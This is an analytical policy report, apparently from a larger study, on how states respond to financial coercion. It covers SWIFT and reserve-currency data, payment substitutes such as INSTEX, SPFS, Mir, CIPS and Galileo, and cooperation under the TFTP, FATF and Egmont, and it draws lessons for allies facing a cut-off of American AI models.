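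Data on imposed sanctions omit threats that worked, and this selection problem is especially serious for allies. Drezner's theory predicts that allies will often concede before a sanction begins. The few allies that do appear in the data are therefore likely to be those with the worst relations with the sender, such as Turkey. Generalising from them would exaggerate how a typical ally reacts to an imposed sanction, and would miss allies that complied and quietly began to diversify.

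### Payments and trade in renminbi

China's currency, the renminbi, is the most obvious alternative for governments that want to avoid both the dollar and the euro. Swift's *Global Currency Tracker* (2026) gives the renminbi's monthly share of the value of payments sent over the Swift network. The share was about 2.2 per cent in March 2022, just after the first large sanctions on Russia over the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and had fallen to 1.9 per cent by January 2023. It then rose to a peak of 4.74 per cent in July 2024, before falling to 2.75 per cent in May 2026.

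If the sanctions caused the rise, they took about a year to do so, and something later reversed most of it. The figures are also weak evidence about American allies, because Hong Kong handles about three quarters of the renminbi payments made outside mainland China.

The renminbi has a stronger position in trade finance, the letters of credit and similar documents through which banks help exporters get paid. In May 2026 it had 7 per cent of that market on Swift, ahead of the euro at 5.5 per cent but far behind the dollar at 82.5 per cent. The renminbi's share had been 7.7 per cent in July 2025, according to Trade Treasury Payments' *Renminbi retains sixth spot in global currency rankings, SWIFT tracker reports* (2025). Trade finance is only a rough guide to invoicing, because companies settle many invoices without a letter of credit.

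The dollar has recently gained ground in payments. The figures for August 2026 come from Voronoi's *Charted* (2026), which also uses Swift's data.

| Share of the value of payments on Swift | July 2025 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar | 47.9% | 50.7% | 52.1% |
| Euro | 23.1% | 22.4% | 21.4% |
| Renminbi | 2.9% | 2.8% | 3.3% |

Europeans have wanted more financial independence from Washington since at least 2018, but the euro's share of settlements through Swift fell from 23.98 per cent in October 2025 to 20.82 per cent in October 2026, a record low. Russian state news agencies reported both figures, the first in TASS's *Dollar's share in international settlements in October down to February 2024 lows* (2025) and the second in RIA Novosti's *Доля евро в расчетах через SWIFT достигла исторического минимума* (2026).

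However, Swift's figures are most likely to miss the strongest responses to sanctions, because they count only messages on Swift's own network. Once the EU disconnects a Russian bank, the bank's payments drop out of the figures, whatever currency it now uses. If the bank has moved from euros to renminbi on another network, the dollar's share on Swift rises.

In *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says*, Ding (2026) reports that China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, puts the renminbi's share of global payments at 6 to 7 per cent. His figure adds transactions inside banks and on CIPS, China's own cross-border payment system, to Swift data, which alone show 3 to 4 per cent. Pan has an obvious interest in the higher number, but the Swift data do omit these transactions. Swift also warns that its shares can change when banks adopt new message types or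 use the network less.

### The dollar's share of reserves

The dollar made up 56.70 per cent of the world's currency reserves in the second quarter of 2026, down from 57.18 per cent in the first quarter, according to the latest IMF figures. The euro's share rose from 20.04 to 20.60 per cent. NEWSru.co.il's *Bank of America* (2026) reports these numbers along with Bank of America's estimate of what central banks bought and sold.

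The distinction is necessary because the IMF values all reserves in dollars. If a central bank holds $57 billion in dollars and the equivalent of $43 billion in other currencies, and those currencies gain 8 per cent against the dollar, its dollar share falls from 57 to 55.1 per cent even if it trades nothing. The dollar fell sharply in spring 2025, and exchange rates explained 92 per cent of the decline in its reserve share, according to an IMF calculation that Strohecker and Ranasinghe quote. IMF staff made the point in the title of their article, *Dollar's Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter* (Kwende, Nephew and Sánchez-Muñoz, 2025).

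In the second quarter of 2026, price changes had the opposite effect and hid part of a real shift away from the dollar. American government bonds rose in value while the euro and European bonds fell. After adjusting for this, Bank of America's analysts put the fall in the dollar's share at 0.94 percentage points, about twice the official figure, and called it the first significant move from the dollar into other traditional reserve currencies. They estimate that central banks bought about $220 billion in euro assets and sold only about $8 billion in dollar assets, so the shift came mostly from putting new money into other currencies.

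The analysts attribute the shift to several causes, including American public finances and geopolitics. The quarter also ended less than three weeks after the June order, too soon for these figures to show a reaction to it.

Reserve data are also incomplete. Central banks report the composition of their reserves to the IMF voluntarily and in confidence, so outsiders see world totals but usually cannot tell which states changed their holdings. The IMF used to list reserves whose currency it did not know as "unallocated". Starting with the figures for the third quarter of 2025, it has estimated the missing data instead, and it has revised the series back to 2000. A difference between an old published share and a new one may therefore reflect the change in method.

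In *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Brad Setser and Alex Etra argue that observers pay far too much attention to these small movements. They point out that the world's stock of dollar reserves has changed little in ten years, while state banks and public pension funds have built up large dollar holdings that reserve data leave out. Japan's public pension fund has $986 billion in foreign assets, nearly as much as the government's $1.1 trillion in reserves. A close American ally could therefore become more exposed to the dollar even while its official dollar reserves stayed flat or fell.

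The renminbi has gained little from any diversification by central banks. It made up only about 2 per cent of reserves at the end of 2025, below its 2022 peak, according to Bursa's *The US dollar continues to dominate central bank foreign exchange reserves*.

### What central banks say they will do

Surveys suggest a much larger shift away from the dollar than data on actual holdings do. Mann (2026), in *For the First Time, Central Banks Plan to Hold Fewer Dollars*, describes a survey of ninety central banks and wealth funds in which, for the first time, more planned to cut than to raise their dollar holdings over the next decade. La Tribune's *Les banques centrales accélèrent leur diversification du dollar vers l'or et l'euro* (2026) reports that 5 per cent of reserve managers were considering holding more dollars, 16 per cent more euros and 32 per cent more gold.

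The World Gold Council, an industry body, surveyed 76 central banks. According to EconoTimes' *Dollar's Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (2026), 74 per cent expected the dollar's share of global reserves to be lower in five years. Their answers should not count as intentions, because the question was about the world as a whole and a reserve manager can expect that decline while planning to keep every dollar.

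Sanctions are only one of the reasons central banks give for holding gold. Bindseil, Daskalova and Senner (2026) report that about a quarter of the central banks in the council's 2024 survey mentioned either the risk of sanctions or expected changes in the global monetary order. These concerns were more common in emerging and developing economies. Since the figure combines two answers, the share worried about sanctions alone could be much smaller.

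### Applying this to AI models

States that experience or expect coercion tend to reduce their exposure to it, and they would probably do the same if the sanction were loss of access to AI. For allies, this is an inference from the behaviour of adversaries, who have more to fear from coercion and less to lose by cutting ties.

The gold study also suggests that an ally that loses only American models might turn to another foreign supplier before it pays for a model of its own. When only one currency issuer imposes sanctions, states have less need of gold because they can use another currency. A second reserve currency resembles a second foreign provider, while gold in a domestic vault resembles an open-weight model on domestic computers, since no foreign government can withdraw either. But most of the other leading models are Chinese, and an ally that distrusts both the United States and China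 would be in much the same position as a state under joint sanctions, with more reason to want a model it controls.

Financial responses have taken months or years. Arslanalp and colleagues find that central banks begin buying gold about five months after a rise in economic uncertainty, partly because their boards must approve a change in strategy. Users who only need to switch to another model should move much faster than central banks, and governments that want to train their own models will be slower.

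Announced and actual diversification are likely to differ at least as much in AI as in finance, and the same measurement errors are possible. If a country spends €60 million on American models and €40 million on domestic ones, and American developers halve their prices, the American share of spending falls from 60 to 43 per cent without any change in use. A ministry that moves to an open-weight model on its own servers disappears from the providers' usage figures, just as a disconnected bank disappears from Swift's. To find out whether allies are leaving American providers, researchers will need to count the work each model does, including work on private servers, and compare it with what the same users did before June 2026.

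## Case histories of substitutes for SWIFT, the dollar and GPS

Reserve data show where states keep their money, but the histories of particular projects are better evidence of whether building an alternative can free a state from dependence on a system that another state controls. Since 2014 Russia, China and several European governments have set up alternatives to payment systems that Washington can block, and Europe began building an alternative to GPS before then. Some of these projects are heavily used today, while one closed after a single sale.

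SWIFT carries messages, but money moves only when banks adjust the accounts they hold with one another. Most of the accounts used for dollar payments are at banks in the United States. A country that replaces SWIFT therefore still needs American banks to trade in dollars, and the US government can threaten foreign banks with the loss of their US accounts.

### European trade with Iran after 2018

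On 8 May 2018 the United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and announced that it would reimpose its sanctions. These included secondary sanctions, which punish foreign companies for dealing with Iran even when no American takes part. France, Germany and the UK wanted to save the deal, under which Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for trade. According to the European Commission's 2021 *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*, European companies that stayed in Iran risked fines of up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, a place on the US Treasury's blacklist, or the loss of their accounts with American banks.

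The EU's quickest response was to update its 1996 blocking statute, which forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex. The statute also voids foreign court rulings based on those laws and lets companies sue for the damage they suffer. The EU added the renewed American sanctions on Iran to the annex on 7 August 2018, three months after the US announced them, at little public expense.

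The statute had a modest effect. Between August 2018 and March 2021 the European Commission received 63 formal notifications of harm, 28 of them about Iran and the rest about Cuba. This count doesn't measure how many companies complied with American sanctions, because a company that reported doing so would have been admitting an offence. Courts also disagreed about what the statute required. In October 2018 a Hamburg court let a bank drop a logistics company over the risk of American sanctions, reasoning that the statute did not oblige anyone to trade against their own commercial interests. Six weeks later another chamber of the same court ordered a telecoms company to restore service to an Iranian bank. In April 2020 the Commission itself allowed Clearstream, a German securities depository, to comply with American law.

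The French oil company Total had a contract to develop part of Iran's South Pars gas field, on which it had spent less than €40 million. After the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal (the JCPOA), Total announced that it would leave Iran unless Washington gave it a waiver. Its *US withdrawal from the JCPOA* (2018) sets out what it stood to lose by staying: American banks took part in more than 90 per cent of its financing, American investors held over 30 per cent of its shares, and it had more than $10 billion invested in the United States. In Germany, by comparison, the maximum fine for breaching the blocking statute is €500,000, so a company in Total's position would obey the Americans even if it were certain that Europe would punish it.

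In January 2019 France, Germany and the UK also founded INSTEX, the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges, to let companies trade with Iran without sending money across the border. A European company that bought Iranian goods would pay a European company that had sold goods to Iran, and a partner body in Tehran would match payments on the Iranian side. This works only if trade is roughly balanced. If European companies sell €100 million of goods to Iran and buy €20 million, the buyers' payments cover only €20 million of what the sellers are owed, and INSTEX must find the other €80 million in euros. European purchases of Iranian oil could have filled the gap, but they ended in May 2019 when the United States cancelled the waivers allowing them.

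INSTEX took fourteen months to complete its first transaction, a sale of about €500,000 of blood treatment medication in March 2020. It never completed another, and its shareholders, by then ten European governments, voted to dissolve it in March 2023.

INSTEX's founders and one of its early supporters disagree about who was to blame for its failure. The founders' joint statement, *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (2023), published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO), blames Iran. It says that demand from European exporters was strong and that Iran blocked every proposal after the first. Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*, whose author co-wrote the first public paper proposing such a company, mostly blames the Europeans. It says that governments invested little in INSTEX and never gave it access to the euros it needed. It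 adds that junior officials ran INSTEX at first, and that finance ministries and central banks often resisted helping a project meant to blunt American sanctions.

Both accounts could be right, since Iran had little reason to cooperate with a channel that could not be used to pay for its oil. INSTEX also avoided a direct test of American power by concentrating on humanitarian goods, which the sanctions largely exempted. Even that trade needed government help because banks were afraid to handle it. INSTEX did nothing to replace the American loans, shareholders and assets that Total had left Iran to protect.

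### European payment projects in 2026

The EU is now deciding whether to use the blocking statute again. The United States had already sanctioned the International Criminal Court's prosecutor and several judges, and on 9 October 2026 it put the court itself on its sanctions list. In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) urges the Commission to activate the statute before a temporary American licence expires. Eunews (2026) reports that Spain and Slovenia asked for this in May. The statute's annex still covers only American measures on Cuba and Iran (European Commission, *What is the blocking statute?*), so the Commission would have to extend it.

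Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, has called the statute a last resort. On 9 November she said the EU had just under six months to find alternatives, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026), and the Commission gave no date for a decision. The EU may simply want to avoid a quarrel with the United States. But the experience with Iran is also a reason for caution, because extending the statute would put the court's banks and suppliers in Total's position.

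The digital euro would be an electronic means of payment from the European Central Bank, usable across the euro area. It is a more ambitious project and does not depend on companies defying Washington. The European Parliament's economic committee backed it on 23 June 2026, and its aim is to make the euro area less reliant on American credit cards, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Digital euro clears key hurdle as EU seeks to break free* (2026). On 9 July the full Parliament voted to open negotiations with the other EU institutions, according to trend.at's *EU-Parlament für Verhandlungen über digitalen Euro bereit* (2026). The digital euro could launch by 2029, according to Euronews' *Digitaler Euro* (2026). A group of European banks already launched a payment app, Wero, in 2024.

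The Commission proposed the digital euro in 2023, so these votes were not a response to the June cut-off of American AI models, which came only days or weeks before them. The European Parliament's *Digital euro* (2026) presents the project both as a private, secure and innovative way for citizens to pay and as a way to rely less on non-EU providers. The digital euro cannot reduce American power over payments until people can use it.

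### Russia's SPFS and Mir

Russia had eight years between the threat to disconnect it from SWIFT and the cut-off. The United States made the threat in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, and Visa and Mastercard stopped serving cards from several sanctioned Russian banks that year. The Bank of Russia also began work in 2014 on its own messaging network, SPFS, and a national card system, Mir. The first Mir cards appeared in December 2015, and SPFS handled its first transaction for a company other than a bank in December 2017.

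SPFS, Russia's substitute for SWIFT, was a poor one at first. It cost more than SWIFT until the central bank cut the fee to about one rouble per message in 2018, and at that time it still worked only inside Russia. Bankers saw it as a last resort. It had over 400 member institutions in March 2018, but only 23 foreign banks had joined by the end of 2020.

In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU, the United States, the UK and Canada agreed to remove seven Russian banks from SWIFT. Sberbank, the largest Russian bank, followed in June, but Gazprombank stayed connected because European customers were still paying it for gas. About 300 Russian banks had been using SWIFT, so the ban was far from complete. Some European governments had hesitated to impose it, partly because their lenders had $30 billion at stake in Russia. They also hesitated partly because Russia already had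 a substitute, SPFS, which shows that a substitute can weaken the case for a cut-off before anyone needs to rely on it.

When Visa and Mastercard suspended their operations in Russia in March 2022, the Visa and Mastercard cards that Russian banks had already issued stopped working abroad. They kept working inside the country because the operator of Mir, Russia's domestic card network, had been processing all domestic card payments since 2015. The government had also guaranteed Mir a market by requiring public employees and pensioners to receive their salaries and pensions on Mir cards. By the end of 2023, Mir accounted for more than half of card payments in Russia.

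The United States and the EU then acted against the substitutes. In September 2022 the US Treasury warned foreign banks that new agreements with Mir's operator could expose them to sanctions, and within weeks the main Turkish banks that accepted Mir had stopped doing so. The United States sanctioned the operator in February 2024. In June 2024 the EU banned its banks operating outside Russia from using SPFS. In November the Treasury warned that it would aggressively target any foreign institution that joined SPFS from then on.

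SPFS had about 550 members by early 2024, roughly 150 of them foreign, and it needed many more foreign banks to be useful for trade. Each of those banks had to weigh the Russian business it might gain against the risk of losing its dollar accounts. The Treasury could therefore limit the network just by making membership too risky for the next bank, without having to disable any Russian computers. SPFS and Mir greatly reduced Western power over payments inside Russia, but they reduced it much less over payments that cross the border.

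### China's CIPS

China's central bank launched the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) in October 2015, although no one had cut China off. Beijing wanted to promote the renminbi abroad whether or not it expected sanctions. Unlike SPFS, CIPS clears and settles payments in renminbi as well as carrying messages. Direct participants hold accounts in the system, and indirect participants use it through direct participants.

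| Date | Direct participants | Indirect participants |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, 2015 | 19 | 176 |
| End of 2025 | 193 | 1,573 |
| End of March 2026 | 194 | 1,597 |

The first two rows come from Zhou (2026), *MNCs drive expansion of China's CIPS*, and the third from FXC Intelligence (2026), a payments research company. By June 2026 CIPS had 210 direct participants and reached more than 5,200 banking institutions, according to the Hong Kong exchange operator HKEX (2026). HKEX was announcing a partnership with CIPS at the time. Those larger numbers may overstate how much banks use CIPS, since a bank that can receive a CIPS payment may rarely do so.

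Payment volumes are better evidence. CIPS handled a record average of 920.5 billion renminbi ($133.5 billion) a day in March 2026, in only about 36,000 transactions. The average payment was over 25 million renminbi, so the system mostly handles large transfers. FXC Intelligence links the surge to the American attacks on Iran and to reports that Iran was demanding tolls in renminbi in the Strait of Hormuz, though an economist it cites also credits the currency's stability and the growing number of participants. By May the daily average had fallen by 27 per cent, to 674 billion renminbi, still 5 per cent more than a year earlier. CHIPS, the main private clearing system for dollars, handles close to $2 trillion a day, about twenty times the May average for CIPS.

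CIPS lets China and its trading partners pay each other without going through American banks if both sides accept renminbi, which reduces American power over that trade. However, CIPS still relies on SWIFT to carry the messages for a large share of its transactions, and a foreign bank that used CIPS to help a sanctioned company could still lose its dollar accounts.

### Galileo and GPS

Europe built Galileo, its largest substitute, without ever having been cut off from GPS. GPS belongs to the American military, which for years deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. The United States stopped this in May 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the mere possibility of denial drove Europe to fund Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. They advise states that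 want to avoid a wasteful race for domestic AI to study why Europe went ahead with Galileo despite its long alliance with Washington.

Europe built Galileo partly because it feared being denied GPS, but its governments also wanted a share of the satellite navigation industry and more accurate positioning than GPS then offered. They approved Galileo in March 2002 and planned to have it working by 2008, but the attempt to share the cost with private companies failed in 2007, and the first services began only in December 2016. EU budgets set aside about €19.5 billion for Galileo and a smaller companion system: about €3.4 billion for 2007 to 2013, €7.1 billion for 2014 to 2020 and €9 billion for 2021 to 2027. Most new smartphones now use Galileo alongside GPS.

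The United States at first opposed Galileo, partly because Europe planned to put an encrypted government signal in the same part of the spectrum as a new American military signal. In a war, American forces could not have jammed Galileo without also jamming their own signal. The two sides settled this in an agreement signed in June 2004. Europe changed its signals so that each side could jam the other's civilian service locally without harming its own military one, and both adopted a common design for a civilian signal. As a result, receivers can combine satellites from the two systems and often get a better position than from either alone.

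The agreement left the United States able to deny Galileo on a battlefield, but not to switch off satellite navigation across Europe. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would lack the equipment to degrade the civilian signal worldwide. In Clayton and colleagues' model, this kind of binding promise can persuade other countries to stay with a hegemon's system. But the announcement came five years after Europe had approved Galileo, and Europe continued building it.

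A shared substitute can also leave a partner dependent on the others. After the Brexit vote, the EU refused to let Britain keep full access to Galileo's encrypted service, although Britain had helped pay for it. Britain considered building its own navigation system but dropped the idea in 2020. An ally thinking of joining a European project to build an AI model would have the same reason to ask whether it would keep access if it left.

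### What separated working substitutes from symbolic ones

| Substitute | Time to first use | Use | Effect on the coercer's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking statute (Iran update) | 3 months | 28 notifications about Iran in 31 months | Slight |
| INSTEX | 14 months | One sale of about €500,000 | None visible |
| SPFS | About 3 years | About 550 members, 150 of them foreign | Reduced inside Russia, little changed abroad |
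| Mir | Under 2 years | Over half of Russian card payments | Mostly removed inside Russia |
| CIPS | Launched in 2015 | $99 billion a day in May 2026 | Reduced for trade in renminbi |
| Galileo | 14 years | Most new smartphones | General denial no longer possible, local jamming still possible |

Users' incentives explain these results better than speed or technical difficulty. The blocking statute and INSTEX were among the quickest to set up and achieved the least, while Galileo was by far the slowest and most expensive and now works almost everywhere. A phone can use Galileo without giving up GPS, and Russian pensioners had no choice about using Mir. But European companies had to risk their American business to use INSTEX, and foreign banks faced the same problem with SPFS. The substitutes that failed or stalled all needed outsiders to accept that risk voluntarily.

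It also mattered whether the substitute replaced what the coercer could take away. Mir replaced the card processing that Visa and Mastercard withdrew. INSTEX replaced a payment channel, but companies were still vulnerable through their loans, shareholders and American assets.

On this reasoning, a domestic AI model or a downloaded open-weight model should protect an ally fairly well against an order like the one in June 2026, which withdrew the models and threatened nothing else. Users could also run it alongside American models, as phones use Galileo alongside GPS. It would protect the ally much less if Washington punished companies for using it or withheld the chips needed to run it. The treatment of SPFS shows that a coercer may well attack a substitute once it starts attracting foreign users. SPFS belonged to an adversary, though, and Washington let its allies go ahead with Galileo after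 negotiating over the signals.

Galileo is also the most hopeful precedent for safety cooperation, since the United States and Europe reached their 2004 technical agreement while Europe was still building its rival system. Europe's plan gave the United States something to negotiate about, and allies with their own AI models might likewise have more to offer in talks on shared testing than allies that are only customers. But the United States had an unusually concrete reason to agree, because overlapping signals would have directly hampered its military. AI models do not interfere with each other in this way, so the developer's government may see less need for an agreement on how to test them.

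These six substitutes do not establish how often coercion leads to a working alternative. They are well known because they were built, while plans that governments abandoned, like Britain's navigation system, leave much less of a record. The three that American allies built (the blocking statute, INSTEX and Galileo) are all European, so they offer little guidance on Japan, South Korea or Canada, which have no comparable union to share the cost. The cases also do not isolate the fear of a cut-off from other motives, since China wanted a bigger role for its currency and Europe wanted a space industry.

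Deterrence is even harder to observe. The United States has not denied GPS to its European allies since Galileo began service, but it had not done so before either. Galileo may have removed a real danger, or Europe may have spent €19.5 billion protecting itself against a cutoff that would never have happened.

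## Case histories of cooperation under financial coercion

Governments in disputes over payment systems often still need each other's help to trace terrorist and criminal money. This is the closest financial parallel to AI safety cooperation, because its history shows whether states kept working together against a shared danger after one of them used the payment network for coercion.

### The Terrorist Finance Tracking Program

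The Terrorist Finance Tracking Program began after September 2001 with US Treasury orders to SWIFT, an early use of the panopticon effect. The programme was secret until American newspapers revealed it in June 2006. Until the end of 2009, SWIFT kept a copy of even a payment from Lyon to Milan on its American server, according to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022).

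According to Pinsent Masons' *SWIFT will stop some US processing in 2009*, European, Swiss and Belgian data protection authorities soon found that SWIFT had broken the law by supplying the data without telling bank customers. The Belgian authority cleared the company in 2008, according to Swift (2010). In 2007 the Treasury published undertakings about how it handled the data, and a reviewer appointed by the European Commission twice reported that the Treasury was complying with them.

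SWIFT also redesigned its network to keep messages between European banks in Europe. SWIFT's *Distributed messaging topology enables multiple processing zones* puts the cost at €150 million, including a new operating centre in Switzerland. The company wanted more capacity and lower costs, and said the changes would also ease privacy concerns about the American subpoenas.

The new arrangement took effect on 1 January 2010 and gave Europe bargaining power it had lacked. Until then, the Treasury could get all the data by serving an order in the United States. Afterwards, a significant volume of the data was no longer there, as the European Commission (2010) explained when it proposed a new agreement.

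European governments were willing to keep supplying SWIFT data to the United States, and approved a nine-month interim agreement on 30 November 2009, one day before the Lisbon Treaty gave the European Parliament new powers over such deals. The American secretaries of state and the treasury urged Parliament to consent, and Spain's interior minister warned that rejection would leave everyone a little less secure, according to DW's *SWIFT rejected* (2010). Parliament rejected the agreement on 11 February 2010, by 378 votes to 196. Its press release, reproduced in Statewatch's *European Parliament votes down SWIFT agreement with the USA*, mentions concerns about privacy, proportionality and reciprocity. Members may also have wanted to show that they would use their new powers, since this was their first opportunity.

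The gap lasted less than six months. The two sides signed a revised agreement on 28 June, Parliament consented on 8 July, and the agreement entered into force on 1 August.

### The terms of the 2010 agreement

The *Agreement on the processing and transfer of financial messaging data* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2010) allows the Treasury to use European data only against terrorism and its financing. The Treasury must keep each request as narrow as possible and may not ask for data on the Single Euro Payments Area, the scheme for ordinary euro transfers. Europol, the EU's police agency, must confirm that a request meets these conditions before SWIFT may comply. SWIFT then sends the data itself, so the Treasury has no direct access to the European servers.

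American analysts may search the data only for people or organisations they already have reason to link to terrorism, and may not mine it for patterns. The Treasury must delete data within five years unless a search has extracted it. European authorities can ask the Treasury to run searches for them, and the Treasury must also share relevant findings without being asked.

Overseers appointed by SWIFT and the European Commission review the searches and can block them. Between December 2018 and November 2021 they checked all 29,807 searches, questioned 697 and blocked 114 as too broad. The overseers evidently use their power, but blocking about one search in 260 could mean either that the analysts were careful or that the overseers were lenient.

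Europol's check is harder to judge. Europol took an average of two days to check each of the Treasury's 33 requests in that period and never needed to ask for more information. The Commission attributes this to better paperwork from the Treasury. But Europol also receives leads from the programme, which gives it a reason to let the data transfers continue, and the Commission stresses that Europol must keep its checking separate from its work with the Americans on terrorist threats.

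European authorities have used the programme more and more. The monthly averages below are calculated from the Commission's figures.

| Period | Requests from European authorities | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| August 2010 to January 2011 | 15 | 2.5 |
| February 2011 to September 2012 | 94 | 4.7 |
| October 2012 to February 2014 | 70 | 4.1 |
| March 2014 to December 2015 | 192 | 8.7 |
| January 2016 to November 2018 | 402 | 11.5 |
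| December 2018 to November 2021 | 508 | 14.1 |

The European Commission says almost half the leads from all searches in the last period went to Europol and EU member states. A lead is only a piece of information that may help an investigation, and the Treasury complains that European authorities often don't tell it whether the leads were useful. The Commission does describe cases in which leads helped, including the investigation of a terrorist attack in Vienna.

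### Quarrels that did not end the programme

In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, suggested that the agency was reading SWIFT data outside the agreement. Parliament could not suspend the agreement itself, but it voted by 280 to 254 to ask the Commission to do so, according to the European Parliament's *Resolution on the suspension of the TFTP agreement* (2013). Agence Europe's *Commission will not call for TFTP suspension* (2013) reports that the Commission had already declined because it had no evidence of illegal access. The lack of evidence was not very reassuring, since Parliament also complained that no member state had opened an investigation that could have produced any.

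The 2018 dispute over Iran is a better test of how coercion affects cooperation. European requests to the tracking programme rose from 11.5 a month in the period ending that November, when SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, to 14.1 a month in the following three years. Meanwhile, total searches fell by 26 per cent, partly because of the pandemic. European investigators may have had more terrorism cases, so the dispute could still have discouraged some requests, but not enough to stop the increase.

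Europe also considered building its own system. The European Commission's 2010 proposal mentions a long-term ambition to analyse the data within the EU, with American help. In 2013 the Commission concluded that it could not yet justify the project. By then the EU had a say over the American programme and received a steady supply of leads from it, which probably made a separate system seem less worthwhile.

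### Money laundering rules after 2022

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and assesses whether countries follow them. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FATF members restricted Russia's role in the body. In June 2022 they barred it from leadership and advisory roles and from decisions on standards, peer reviews, governance and membership, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine reacts to FATF failing to blacklist Russia*. On 24 February 2023 they suspended its membership, which shut it out of all meetings and documents, according to Dawn's *FATF suspends Russia’s membership over Ukraine war*.

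While suspended, Russia must still implement FATF's standards and pay its dues, and it keeps its rights in the Eurasian Group, a regional body that works with FATF, according to the statements collected in FATF (2024). Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to go further and blacklist Russia, which would restrict Russian access to financial markets. FATF's president, Elisa de Anda, replied in 2025 that suspension was unprecedented and different from any listing process, according to AML Intelligence (2025). The suspension still stood after the June 2026 meeting, and Interfax's *FATF оставила без изменений статус РФ, исключила четыре страны из "серого" списка* (2026) reports that Russia's status had not changed by November.

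Russian officials still say they follow FATF's standards. President Putin repeated this on 1 December 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *Путин* (2026). A week earlier, a deputy governor of the Bank of Russia told a parliamentary committee that the bank was preparing for a FATF assessment in 2028, as Prime's *Банк России готовится к комиссии ФАТФ в 2028 году* (2026) reports. Russia has a practical reason to comply, since a blacklisting could also make banks in friendly countries more reluctant to deal with it. But its assurances are weak evidence of compliance, and FATF's last full evaluation of Russia was in 2019. In 2024, FATF members were worried about ransomware and about Russia's growing financial ties with countries such as Iran and North Korea.

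The remaining members still write rules together. In June 2025 they agreed on a revised payments standard, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Endorses New International Payments Standards, Supports FATF Reports*. FATF's network still covers more than 200 jurisdictions, so the suspension has not produced a rival set of standards.

Information exchange was damaged more than the rules were. The Egmont Group runs a secure network linking national financial intelligence units, the agencies that collect banks' reports of suspicious transactions. In December 2022 the group removed the Russian unit from its official positions and allowed it to attend meetings only remotely, according to Egmont Group (2022). It suspended the unit on 18 October 2023. Egmont Group (2023) attributes a severe loss of trust to the unit's position on its government's actions and its way of communicating.

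Yury Chikhanchin, the head of Russia's financial intelligence unit, told Putin that the suspension helped only criminals. TASS's *Suspending Russia’s Egmont membership only helps criminal underbelly* reports that he said his unit had been working with more than 50 countries on almost 700 financial investigations and was now looking for other channels. If that is roughly right, considerable contact continued for about nineteen months after the first SWIFT bans on Russian banks, though we can't tell from these figures how many foreign units were still answering.

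Ilze Znotina, a columnist for AML Intelligence, welcomed the suspension in *Right decision to suspend Russia from Egmont*. The column's headline describes Russia's requests as political and aimed at opponents. A state that receives such requests has to weigh the chance of catching criminals against the risk of exposing dissidents. Sharing reports of exploitable flaws in AI models poses a similar problem.

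### Humanitarian exemptions and the banks that ignore them

Sanctions can also block payments that the governments imposing them want to allow, such as a charity's wages for nurses in a sanctioned country. Governments mainly deal with this through licences and standing exemptions. To get a licence, the charity applies and waits for an answer. A standing exemption allows a whole class of payments in advance, usually by naming the permitted purposes and the kinds of organisation that may use it.

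Until December 2022, only a few of the UN Security Council's sanctions regimes had a standing humanitarian exemption. That month, Resolution 2664 created one for asset freezes in all of them. It allows the UN, many aid organisations and their partners to make payments and supply goods needed for humanitarian assistance or basic human needs. The Council at first limited the exemption to two years for the sanctions on Islamic State and al-Qaida, but removed that limit in December 2024 with Resolution 2761. The exemption does not override sanctions that governments impose independently, although the United States added similar terms to many of its programmes within weeks.

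An exemption permits a bank to send a payment but does not require it to. Refusing lawful payments out of caution is called overcompliance, and it can make commercial sense. Suppose a bank earns $50 on a charity's transfer and sees a one-in-a-million chance that the payment will lead to a $100 million penalty. The expected penalty is $100, so the bank refuses. An exemption might cut the expected penalty to $10, but if paying a lawyer to confirm that it applies costs $80, the bank would still lose $40 by sending the money. INSTEX's humanitarian trade met the same reluctance.

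Most measurements of the problem come from surveys of charities. In a survey published in 2017 by the Charity & Security Network, an American association of nonprofits, about two thirds of American nonprofits working abroad reported difficulties with banks. Delayed transfers were the most common problem, affecting 37 per cent. The survey relies on the charities' own accounts and does not separate difficulties caused by fear of sanctions from those caused by routine money laundering checks, so it cannot show how many lawful payments banks refused because of sanctions. It also predates Resolution 2664. Some charities responded by carrying cash, which leaves no record for investigators to search, so too much caution by banks can weaken the monitoring that the rules are meant to support.

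FATF took up the exemption much later than the Security Council. In June 2026 it added the exemptions in the two resolutions to its standard on terrorism sanctions, so assessors can now hold countries to them (FATF, 2026). That autumn FATF was still warning against cutting off whole classes of customers and disrupting humanitarian payments, according to a summary in *International cooperation* by the Finnish financial regulator FIN-FSA. The resolution had removed a legal obstacle, but it had not made aid payments profitable for banks.

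The same gap could arise if a government exempted foreign evaluators from restrictions on using an AI model. A developer might still block evaluators if it feared penalties or could not easily tell them apart from other foreign users. To prevent that, the government would have to require developers to give evaluators access, or at least promise not to punish honest mistakes.

### Why cooperation lasted with allies

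If the tracking programme had ended, the US Treasury would have lost European data, and European police would have lost a large share of their leads on terrorist money. Both sides regularly saw the benefit, which must have made it easier for officials to defend the programme when relations were bad.

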